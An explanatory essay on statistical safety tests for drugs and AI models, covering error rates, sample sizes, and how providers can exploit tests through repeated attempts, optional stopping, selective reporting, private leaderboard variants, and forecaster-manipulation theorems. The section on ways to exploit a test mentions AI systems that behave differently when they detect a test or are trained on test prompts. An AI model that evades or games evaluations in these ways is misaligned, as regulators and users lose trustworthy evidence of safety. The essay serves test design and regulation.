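# Strategic Providers and Statistical Safety Tests: How Chance Can Be Exploited and How Tests Can Be Designed Against It

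## What a statistical safety test can show

A statistical safety test is a procedure for deciding, from a limited number of observations, whether a product meets a safety requirement. Medicines regulators have used such tests for decades, and researchers now propose similar ones for artificial intelligence (AI) models. Because the observations are only a sample, a product that falls short of the requirement will sometimes pass by chance, and one that meets it will sometimes fail. Statisticians can calculate how often each error happens, but the calculation can mislead when the company behind the product also knows the odds and plans around them.

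The provider offers a product for approval and profits if it passes. The regulator sets the test and makes the decision. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) study a pharmaceutical company seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They use the economists' terms "agent" for the provider and "principal" for the regulator. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study an AI company as the provider. In both papers the provider knows more than the regulator. Bates and colleagues assume that the company knows exactly how good its drug is, while the regulator doesn't even know how good companies' drugs generally are.

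US drug law has shifted the burden of proof from the government to the manufacturer. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the government had to show that a drug's label was false before it could take the drug off the market (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). A 1912 amendment covered false claims of a cure, but only where the government could prove intent to defraud. The government took the seller of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed promoted for diabetes, to court and showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it. The jury sided with the seller. In 1938, after a poisonous ingredient in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed 107 people, Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it, and in 1962 it also required substantial evidence of effectiveness. For AI, Singh and colleagues write,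 the burden of proving non-compliance still lies with the regulator, who often sees only the model's outputs, and some policy researchers want to shift it to the provider.

A statistical test assigns the burden of proof through its null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data overturn it. When the provider carries the burden, the null hypothesis is that the product fails the requirement. If the null hypothesis were instead that the product is safe, a provider could pass by submitting only ten observations, because so few rarely overturn a null hypothesis. A provider is non-compliant if its product fails the requirement, whatever the test result.

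### A test with 300 prompts

Suppose a rule requires that fewer than 1% of users' prompts (requests) to an AI model get harmful answers. The 1% is only an illustration. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds no major AI framework, including the EU AI Act, that puts a number on acceptable risk. In aviation, by contrast, a function as critical as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. The rule must also define "harmful", because a stricter judge will find a higher rate of harm in the same answers, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out.

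Nobody can work out the true rate by checking every possible answer, because the number of possible answers is the size of the model's vocabulary raised to the power of the answer's length. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as one reason for settling for bounds. The regulator instead draws 300 prompts at random from the population of prompts the model will receive in use, puts each one to the model once, and passes the model if none of the 300 answers is harmful.

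If a model's true harm rate is p, one answer is harmless with probability 1 − p, and 300 independent answers are all harmless with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A model at exactly 1%, which just fails the requirement, passes the test with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The probability of passing is about 0.2% for a model at 2% and about 74% for a model at 0.1%, a tenth of the limit.

Approving a non-compliant product is a type I error, and rejecting a compliant one is a type II error. The significance level, α, is the highest probability with which a non-compliant product passes one run of the test. Here α is 4.9%, because the model at exactly 1% is the best of the non-compliant models and every worse one passes less often. Power is the probability that a compliant product passes, and it depends on the product. It is 74% for the model at 0.1%, but only 22% for a model at 0.5%, even though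 that is half the threshold. A failed test is thus poor evidence that a model is non-compliant and shows only that the provider has not demonstrated compliance.

EUPATI's *Statistics in clinical trials*, a text on medicines research, calls type I errors more serious for patients than type II errors. That is a reasonable default, but a type II error also does harm, because users lose a good product and a good provider that expects to fail may never apply.

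Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the same arithmetic to surgery in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a response to colleagues who reported series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. They reminded them of the rule of thumb that if an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. For 300 clean prompts, that limit is about 1%, which is why 300 is a natural size for this test. Kaur gives 299 as the exact minimum for keeping the error below 5%.

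A regulator who finds 4.9% too high can make the test stricter, for instance by requiring more clean answers. The table gives the probability of passing under several rules.

| Rule for passing | Model at 2% | Model at 1% (α) | Model at 0.1% (power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, none harmful | 13% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 prompts, none harmful | 0.2% | 4.9% | 74% |
| 459 prompts, none harmful | under 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
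| 1,000 prompts, none harmful | under 0.01% | 0.004% | 37% |
| 300 prompts, at most 1 harmful | 1.7% | 20% | 96% |
| 1,000 prompts, at most 4 harmful | under 0.01% | 2.9% | 99.6% |

In the first four rows, α and power fall together. With 1,000 clean answers required, the model at 1% has practically no chance of passing, but the model at 0.1% now fails more often than it passes. Relaxing the rule at 300 prompts raises both α and power. Only the last row improves on the original test in both columns, by combining a larger sample with some tolerance for harmful answers. That test needs more than three times as many prompts as the original.

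Testing for rarer harms takes many more prompts. By Kaur's figures, showing that the rate of harm is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean prompts, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. The largest of the eight evaluation suites in the same paper has 2,100. Kaur concludes that existing suites are adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Under the rule of three, showing that a system meets aviation's standard of one failure in a billion per hour would take three billion hours without a failure.

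### What a pass is worth as evidence

A p-value gives more detail than a pass or fail. It is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. When the null hypothesis covers many rates, the p-value is calculated at the rate that makes such data most likely, here 1%. A clean run of 300 has a p-value of 0.049, a clean run of 100 has 0.37, and a run of 300 with one harmful answer has 0.20. A regulator using the usual 5% level approves when the p-value is 0.05 or lower. The founders of statistical testing disagreed about whether to use p-values or pass/fail decisions. According to the textbook chapter *Statistical significance and sample size calculations*, Ronald Fisher read the p-value as a measure of the strength of evidence, whereas Jerzy Neyman dismissed it and wanted an all-or-nothing decision with known error rates.

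A p-value describes the data under a hypothesis and does not give the probability that the hypothesis is true. So neither a p-value of 0.049 nor an α of 4.9% means that an approved model has a 4.9% chance of being non-compliant. The American Statistical Association lists this as a common misreading in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). Suppose a hundred providers submit non-compliant models with a 1% failure rate, and ten submit compliant models with a 0.1% failure rate. On average, 4.9 of the hundred and 7.4 of the ten will pass. About two in five approved models are then non-compliant, even though the test worked as designed.

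The quality of what reaches the market depends on which providers enter, and that depends partly on money. The provider pays an entry cost, C, to be tested, whatever the result. If the product passes, it can earn at most a reward, R. For a drug, C is mainly the price of a clinical trial, typically millions of dollars, and R comes from a market that Bates and colleagues put at millions or even billions. Singh and colleagues treat C as a fee for entering the market and R as a cap on what the provider may charge. Whether a 4.9% chance of R is worth paying C depends on the ratio between them, so the same test may keep non-compliant providers out of one market and draw them into another. The customary 5% level does not depend on that ratio. Wasserstein and Lazar open with a retired professor's explanation that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and people use it because colleges taught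 it to them.

### What the 4.9% assumes

The figure of 4.9% holds under conditions that are easy to state and not so easy to meet.

The prompts must be independent. Test collections often contain families of prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. Suppose the 300 prompts come in thirty families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. Under a beta-binomial distribution, which Kaur recommends, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 12% chance of passing. A cruder method, which shrinks the sample to its effective size of 158, gives about 20%. Such correlations occur in real tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the uncertainty of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found it was three times as large once he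 allowed for the grouping.

Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 answers, but the card does not give the number that were harmful. A reader can calculate a range for the rate per prompt (0.33% to 3.09%) but cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is the one users experience.

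The prompts must also come from the population that the model will meet after approval. If all the harmful answers are in a language that the test leaves out, 300 clean answers put no limit on the harm in use. Kaur compared two public collections of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users, and found the collections' prompts at least three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. This is limited evidence against the collections, because attack prompts are meant to differ from ordinary ones, and Kaur knows of no large public set of real attacks to compare them with.

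The model under test must also be the model that the provider deploys, and the 4.9% covers only one attempt. Finally, the regulator must fix the number of prompts, what counts as harmful, and when to stop before anyone sees the data. Drug regulators have long insisted on fixing such rules in advance. Under the FDA's guidance on clinical trials, the company should specify the statistical model in the protocol, the plan it writes before the trial. Any later decision about combining hospitals in the analysis should be made by people who do not know which patients received which treatment.

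### Three ways to exploit a test

A provider can exploit the test even when all these conditions hold. It submits a model that it knows to be at 1%, pays C, and hopes to be among the 4.9% that pass by chance. It hides nothing about the data, and α correctly describes its chances. The provider is exploiting chance, and the regulator can respond by changing α, C or R.

A provider can also bias the test by selecting from genuine answers. It may run the test several times and submit only a run with no failures, stop collecting answers while there are still no failures, or find a reason afterwards to exclude a prompt the model failed. The probability that a model at 1% passes is then no longer 4.9%. Wasserstein and Lazar write that running many analyses and reporting only those with certain p-values makes those values "essentially uninterpretable". They recommend disclosing every hypothesis explored,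 every decision about collecting data and every analysis. This relies on the good faith of the provider, who has R to gain by leaving something out.

The provider can also change the system being tested. It might give the regulator a more cautious model than the one it sells, or train the model on the test prompts. The system may also behave differently when it detects a test. Statistical analysis of the 300 answers can't reveal any of this, because they may be a fair sample of behaviour that differs from the system's behaviour in ordinary use.

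Most of the theory's guarantees concern providers that exploit chance or choose among honest data. Bates and colleagues note that the company in their model cannot take hidden actions that affect the trial's outcome, and they contrast this with earlier economic work on trials that allows such actions. Singh and colleagues represent a provider as the probability distribution its evidence comes from, so their model doesn't cover a company that shows the regulator one distribution and its customers another.

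## Repeating, stopping and selecting tests: what was known before 2016

The 4.9% error rate of the 300-prompt test applies to one attempt. Suppose a provider has twenty variants of a model, each non-compliant with a harm rate of exactly 1%. Each variant is tested on its own fresh set of 300 prompts and fails with probability 0.951. The probability that all twenty fail is 0.951²⁰, or about 37%, so at least one passes with probability of about 63%. The provider can then sell a variant that passed, even though it is no safer than the others.

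A provider has the same 63% chance of passing at least once if it submits one model twenty times under different names, as long as the prompts are new each time. On average, its first pass comes at about the twentieth attempt. A model at 2% gains much less, because its chance in a single attempt is only 0.2%. Twenty attempts raise that to 4.6%, and its first pass takes more than 400 attempts on average. Repetition therefore favours products that narrowly miss the requirement, at least while each attempt takes some money or effort. If an attempt takes a few minutes of computer time, a provider can easily make 400.

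### Stopping when the result looks good

A provider can also gain from a single run by choosing when to end it. Suppose the regulator approves at any p-value of 0.05 or lower and lets the provider decide how many prompts to use. A run with no harmful answers reaches that threshold at 299 prompts. If one of the first 299 answers was harmful, the provider can continue, because one harmful answer in 473 also gives a p-value just under 0.05, as do two in 628 and three in 773. A provider that extends its run to each of these points in turn, and reports every answer, will get a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time approved in about 10.7% of cases, more than double the nominal 5%.

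Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the general size of this effect in 1969. They considered an experimenter who tests accumulating data at the 5% level at equally spaced intervals and stops at the first significant result. If there is nothing to find, the chance of a false positive is 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. A table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* has matching figures, and also gives 8% for two looks, 19% for ten and 100% for an unlimited number. Five separate experiments would produce at least one false positive 22.6% of the time, more than the 14.2% for five looks, because later looks reuse earlier data.

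These figures are for continuous measurements that follow a normal distribution. Most AI safety results are pass or fail, and for data of that kind the inflation is slower. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives both, for an experimenter who runs a 5% test after every new pair of observations:

| Looks | Continuous data | Pass/fail data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
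| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The values in the pass/fail column rise slowly at first because a two-sided test of this kind can't reach the 5% level until six pairs in a row have gone the same way, so the first five looks can't give a significant result.

### Reporting only what worked

Researchers can exploit chance after collecting their data by reporting results selectively. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives the example of researchers who measure a mental ability in four ways and correlate each measure with the same learning task. If there is no real association and the four tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The researchers can raise this chance further by dropping outliers, inventing a new score or looking only at one age group. An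 AI provider can likewise run four collections of prompts and report only one.

*Examining publication bias* distinguishes suppressing whole studies (the file-drawer effect) from changing a study's analysis (p-hacking). A regulator that holds the raw data can redo an analysis and discover that the conclusion depends on one odd exclusion, but it cannot do this for a study it doesn't know about.

### Correcting for the number of attempts

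The simplest remedy for repetition is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of attempts. If the regulator allows twenty attempts and wants to keep the overall risk at 5%, it must test each attempt at 0.25%. This works even if the attempts are not independent, because the probability that at least one passes cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. A model with a 1% failure rate gives n clean answers with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 0.25% at n = 597. So the regulator must ask for 597 clean answers instead of 300, and a good model with a 0.1% failure rate then passes only about 55% of the time instead of 74%. A provider that plans to try only once faces the same stricter test as one that plans to try twenty times.

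| Attempts | Model at 1% passes 300 prompts at least once | Clean prompts needed to keep this below 5% | Model at 0.1% passes the stricter test in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 299 | 74% |
| 5 | 22% | 459 | 63% |
| 20 | 63% | 597 | 55% |
| 100 | 99% | 757 | 47% |

The number of prompts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from twenty attempts to a hundred adds just 160 prompts to each test. The correction is therefore practical, but it works only if the regulator knows how many attempts the provider makes. A provider that declares five attempts, takes the 459-prompt test and secretly makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of getting a model with a 1% failure rate through, about the same as with twenty attempts and no correction.

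For repeated looks within one trial, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary because successive looks share data. Group-sequential designs account for this overlap. The experimenter plans a fixed number of looks and sets a threshold below 5% for each, chosen so that the overall error rate is 5%. In the Pocock design every look has the same threshold, which is 2.94% for two looks (Bonferroni would give 2.5%) and about 2.2% for three. For ten looks it is 1.07%, which McPherson published in 1974 in a two-page note for doctors. McPherson also wanted the trial protocol to state the number and timing of the looks, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The O'Brien-Fleming design starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it at later looks. With three looks its thresholds correspond to p-values of about 0.05%,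 1.4% and 4.5%, so a trial that runs to the end loses almost nothing compared with a single test.

These designs can also reduce the average amount of data needed. According to calculations in *Sequential Analysis*, a two-look Pocock trial with 90% power needs a maximum sample 10% larger than that of an ordinary trial. But if the drug works as well as its developers assumed, the Pocock trial will use 22% fewer patients on average, because it often stops at the first look. The trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine had five planned analyses.

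In 1983 Lan and DeMets removed the need to fix the number and dates of the looks. The experimenter decides in advance how quickly the trial may use up its 5% allowance for false positives as data come in, and recalculates the threshold at each look. But the decision to look must not depend on the results so far, and a company that watches its own data every day would find that hard to guarantee. Statisticians have since developed measures of evidence that stay valid under any stopping rule. Regulators were slow to accept trial designs with repeated looks, and Gluud and Thorlund date the first endorsements by the FDA and its European counterpart to 1998.

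The remedy for selective reporting is preregistration, in which the provider files its plan before collecting data, including the outcome it will use to judge the product. In the psychologists' example, naming one of the four measures in advance lowers the false-positive rate from 18.5% to 5%. A public register also lets readers see which trials began but never reported a result.

All of these remedies require the regulator to know about every attempt. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of attempts, a group-sequential threshold is valid only if nobody took an extra look at the data, and a register is of little use if the provider can run the study first and register it only when it has gone well. An AI company can easily do this because it can privately prompt its own model at little cost.

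If the regulator can see the results of every run, it can pool them, which is better than dividing α. Twenty runs of the same model on 300 prompts each can be treated as one run of 6,000 prompts. In that run, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time will give about 60, and a model that does so 0.1% of the time will give about six. One clean run among the twenty is then very weak evidence that the model is safe.

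Private rehearsals do not raise α, however, if the official test uses new prompts. Suppose the provider tests its twenty variants privately and submits only one that had a clean run. That variant's chance of passing on 300 new prompts is still 4.9%, because luck with the old prompts doesn't carry over. The regulator has to count the official attempts, including those made through other companies. It can also charge for each attempt to make repetition unprofitable.

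### What a reused test set gives away

New test questions are expensive when people have to write and mark them, so organisers reuse old ones. Kaggle, a company that has hosted machine-learning competitions since 2010, gives participants test items without the correct labels. Participants can submit predicted labels repeatedly, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score on one part of the test set. Kaggle keeps the rest for the final ranking. It also limits how often participants may submit and, to some extent, how many decimals of the score they see.

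A participant can learn something about the hidden labels from every score. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack that uses this and needs no skill at prediction. The participant submits many lists of random yes/no answers, discards those that score below half, and answers each question by majority vote among the rest. The remaining lists match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. On a rough calculation, 500 random lists scored against 4,000 labels produce a final list that looks about 58% accurate, though its true accuracy on new items is 50%.

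Blum and Hardt measure the damage by the leaderboard error, which is the largest gap at any time between the best score displayed and the true score of the best submission so far. With n labels and k submissions, their attack produces an error of at least order √(k/n) on a leaderboard like Kaggle's.

Their remedy, the Ladder, gives participants less information. The organiser chooses a step size η and keeps a record of the participant's best error rate. The organiser then calculates each new submission's error rate on the hidden labels. If this is lower than the record by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, publishes it and makes it the new record. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old record again. With η = 0.01 and a record of 0.20, a submission with an error rate of 0.195 gets 0.20 back, and the participant can't tell whether it was slightly better or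 much worse. A submission with an error rate of 0.188 gets 0.19.

The participant learns something new only when the record falls, and since an error rate lies between 0 and 1, this can happen only about 1/η times. That limits the number of different histories of feedback a participant could ever see, and so the number of submissions that could ever follow from them. Blum and Hardt count at most 2^B histories after t submissions, where B = (1/η + 2) log(4t/η). They then add up, over all these possible submissions, the probability that the sample misjudges one. The probability that the published record is wrong by more than ε + η comes out at no more than

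exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1).

A smaller η gives finer scores but reveals more information. With the best choice of η, the leaderboard error is with high probability at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With n = 4,000 labels, raising the number of submissions k from 10 to 1,000 increases √(k/n) tenfold but the Ladder's bound by only about 13%. Because of the cube root, halving the bound takes roughly eight times as many labels. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can have an error below order √(log(k)/n), even if participants fix all their submissions in advance. They leave open the gap between this lower bound and the Ladder's upper bound.

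In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the Kaggle-style score became badly biased as submissions accumulated, while a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size stayed within the deviation expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 valid submissions from a real Kaggle competition and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors, but it isn't evidence that real competitors cheat, because that competition had little overfitting.

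The Ladder guarantees the accuracy of the best score only and gives no estimate for the other submissions. When the organiser keeps one record per participant, it also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one participant holds M accounts, the number of labels sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M, so the number sufficient for twenty accounts is about twenty times the number for one. Blum and Hardt offer a more conservative version that keeps one record for each rank on the leaderboard, whoever holds it, so the organiser doesn't need to know which accounts belong to the same participant.

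### Selection in registered drug trials

Drug trials are useful for studying selection because the stakes are high and there is a public register. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, collected 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials on the American register ClinicalTrials.gov. All the p-values were for primary outcomes, the measures used to judge whether a trial has succeeded. The trials were in phase II, which is typically small, or phase III, on which the FDA mainly bases its approval.

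If companies altered failing results just enough to make them significant, p-values would spike just below 0.05. Earlier studies had found such spikes in academic journals. Adda and colleagues found none in the trials they studied. (They excluded Colgate-Palmolive's trials, which reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of 150 results, apparently by mistake.) They did find a jump at the 5% threshold in smaller companies' phase III trials, with more results on the significant side than a smooth curve would give. They read this as a sign that some companies had concealed non-significant results.

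They also compared the two phases. Among trials by universities, government agencies and other non-commercial sponsors, about 35% of results were significant in both phases. Among company trials, the share rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III. Part of this rise is innocent, because companies often drop a drug after a poor phase II result, which Adda and colleagues call selective continuation. To estimate how much of the rise this could explain, they linked phase II trials to the phase III trials that followed, matching them by drug, disease and date. For the ten largest companies, selective continuation explained all but 3.4 percentage points of the rise, and that remainder was not statistically significant. For smaller companies, it left 18.4 of 25.8 points unexplained.

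Those 18.4 points are indirect evidence, since nobody observed the missing results. The estimate assumes that a phase III trial will on average give as strong a result as a similar phase II trial. Phase III trials are usually larger, and a larger trial gives a smaller p-value for the same effect, so trial size may explain some of the 18.4 points without any misreporting. But this effect would have to occur mainly in small companies, and it wouldn't explain the jump at 5%. Adda and colleagues suggest that small companies have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose. They also cite a study that found small companies less likely to meet the legal requirement to report results to the register. The register seems to have prevented the crudest manipulation, but it left companies some room to withhold results where enforcement is weak.

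### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023, shows users two anonymous answers to a prompt and asks which is better. Its operators use these votes to estimate a score for each model with the Bradley-Terry method, which is also used to rank sports teams. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million such comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers acknowledge that they work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

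Providers were testing unreleased models under false names, according to comparisons collected from the site between January and March 2025. Meta tested 27 such variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they never released. If each score is a true value plus random error, the highest of several scores is on average higher than that model's true value, even when all the models are equally good.

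To test this, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The identical copies are the cleaner comparison, but one pair is weak evidence of the average gain. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. The paper's own simulated gains are larger and inconsistent, at about 50 points for twenty variants in the text and about 100 for ten in the summary of findings.

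LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It objected that the 100-point gain came from drawing random numbers with an arbitrary spread, and its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies lay within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider that keeps the higher score is exploiting random error.

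LMArena's better argument was that votes keep coming in after a model's release. The new votes played no part in the choice of the variant, so the advantage from lucky early votes fades. Fresh prompts protect a safety test for the same reason. New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. A provider that tests 27 variants can find the one that Arena users like best, and LMArena counts this as a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a weblog on AI, thought that the operators' first reply on social media missed the main point, that vendors could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the winner.

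The paper had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores, including those of private variants, and for a public limit on how many variants a provider could test at once, for example three. LMArena adopted neither. It promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The LMArena rules of September 2025 apply a similar label, "preliminary", to any released model that had been tested anonymously, but they require only "enough" fresh votes and give no number. The April 2026 version, published under the organisation's new name, Arena, adds that nobody can pause or end the test of a public model once it has begun, and that the score will appear when the test is complete, which prevents optional stopping for public models. Providers may still test several unreleased variants, see the results in private and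 withdraw any of them, and the rules don't require anyone to publish how many there were.

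## Tests of forecasters that an ignorant forecaster can pass, 1998 to 2011

The Bonferroni correction and the group-sequential designs each guard against one known trick. In the late 1990s, economists and statisticians asked more generally whether a forecaster who knows the test in advance can always find a way to pass it. The forecaster claims to know the probabilities of future events, such as rain tomorrow, but may know nothing about them. The tester doesn't know the probabilities and can only compare the forecasts with what happens.

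### Calibration without knowledge

One day's weather can't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, so testers look at many days together. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will eventually be calibrated, so experts who know those probabilities can pass the test by reporting them.

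A calibration test is much worse at detecting ignorance. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain on the rainy days and 0% on the dry days, and the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

The second forecaster still has to know that it rains half the time. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed method, Nature can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Rain then follows every low forecast and never follows a high one, so the forecaster is badly calibrated.

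This trick fails if Nature has to choose the weather before seeing the day's forecast. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. The rainy days will then fall about equally into the two groups, and if it rains half the time, both forecasts are nearly right. If it rains more often, the forecaster moves to a higher pair. Foster and Vohra showed that a randomising forecaster can bring the announced probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather does. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), the error of the known randomised methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T days, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many days, and no method can do better in general.

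### Why other finite tests fail too

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem extends well beyond calibration. Under any rule for comparing forecasts with outcomes, if a forecaster who announces the truth passes with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for bad luck, then an ignorant forecaster can pass with the same probability.

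A two-day test shows how an ignorant forecaster can pass. There are four possible histories: rain on both days, rain then dry, dry then rain, and dry on both days. Before the first day, the forecaster announces a theory, which gives a probability to each history. To be as strict as ε = 25% allows, the tester marks histories in order from least to most likely under the theory, stopping before their total probability exceeds 25%. The forecaster fails if a marked history occurs.

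This test can reject any fixed theory, because every theory must give at least one of the four histories a probability of 25% or less, and the tester will mark that history. For example, a forecaster who says it will definitely rain on both days fails on the other three histories.

The ignorant forecaster therefore picks one of the four histories at random, gives it a probability of 10%, and gives each of the others 30%. The tester can mark only the 10% history, since a second one would bring the total to 40%. The forecaster fails only if the weather matches the random pick, which has a probability of 25% whatever the weather turns out to be. The forecaster therefore passes with a probability of 75%, the same as the test guarantees an expert.

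A longer test with a smaller ε doesn't help. Ten days have 1,024 possible histories. With ε = 5%, the forecaster can pick 51 of them at random and declare each slightly less likely than the rest. The tester can then mark only those 51, and the chance that the actual history is among them is 51/1,024, or just under 5%.

In these examples the forecaster's strategy is easy to find. Sandroni's argument shows that a passing strategy exists for every finite test, however complicated. The argument has three steps and relies on the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let P be the true distribution of the weather, ζ (zeta) the forecaster's rule for drawing a theory at random, and V(P, ζ) the probability that the forecaster passes.

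1. Suppose Nature has to choose P first and the forecaster gets to see it. The forecaster can announce P itself, and by assumption the truth passes with probability at least 1 − ε. So for every P there is a reply that makes V at least 1 − ε.
2. The minimax theorem says that if both players may randomise, it makes no difference to the result who has to commit first. In symbols, max over ζ of min over P of V(P, ζ) equals min over P of max over ζ of V(P, ζ). The theorem applies because a test over m days has only 2^m histories. There are infinitely many theories, but the test can treat them in only finitely many different ways.
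3. The forecaster can therefore commit first and still do as well. Some single ζ gives V(P, ζ) ≥ 1 − ε for every P, including each P under which one particular history is certain. That ζ passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every history.

To find ζ, the forecaster needs to know the test but nothing about the weather. The tester knows the likely verdict before the first day, so she learns nothing from it.

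Sandroni considered tests that end within a fixed number of days and use only the forecasts made along the way. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, removed both restrictions. Their tester may wait as long as she likes before deciding, and may ask for a complete theory in advance, including what the forecaster would have said if the weather had been different. An ignorant forecaster can still choose any number of days and avoid rejection for that long with a probability as close to 1 − ε as desired.

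### Paying forecasters by results

A tester might hope that money will do what a pass mark can't. She could offer a contract with gains for good forecasts and losses for bad ones, set so that only an expert would sign. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, show that this fails for the same reason. One of their contracts pays as follows on a single day's forecast, in arbitrary units of money:

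| Announced chance of rain | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.40 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.35 | −1.15 |
| 100% | 1.10 | −0.40 |
| 0% or 100%, by coin toss (average) | 0.35 | 0.35 |

An expert who reports the true probability always expects a profit of at least 0.10. An ignorant forecaster who announces any fixed number risks a loss. But an ignorant forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between announcing 0% and 100% expects 0.35 whether it rains or not, which is more than the expert expects when the true chance of rain is 50%.

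Olszewski and Sandroni made two assumptions that favor the tester: the expert always tells the truth, and the ignorant forecaster is so cautious that it signs a contract only if the expected payment is acceptable in the worst case. Even so, they proved that the ignorant forecaster will sign any contract that an almost perfectly informed expert would sign, provided that any payment the forecaster has to make exceeds some minimum amount. By tossing a coin to choose its forecasts, the forecaster replaces uncertainty about the weather, which it can't measure, with a risk whose odds it knows.

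### Restricting what a forecaster may announce

The argument assumes that an expert could announce any distribution and must still be likely to pass. The argument can fail if the tester rules out some theories in advance. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain is either 20% every day or 80% every day. After enough days the data will show which is right, and an ignorant forecaster can do little better than guess. In Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 paper, the best guaranteed chance of passing in such a case is 0.5 + 0.5ε, or 52.5% when ε is 5%.

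The number of permitted theories matters less than whether the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) gives the example of a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. With unlimited tosses, the tester can check whether the proportion of heads converges to the announced bias, and this test makes no errors of either kind. If a forecaster may also announce mixtures, such as "one of these two coins, chosen at random", the permitted set becomes the exchangeable processes, in which the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. That set is convex (and closed in the technical sense the proof needs), so the impossibility result applies.

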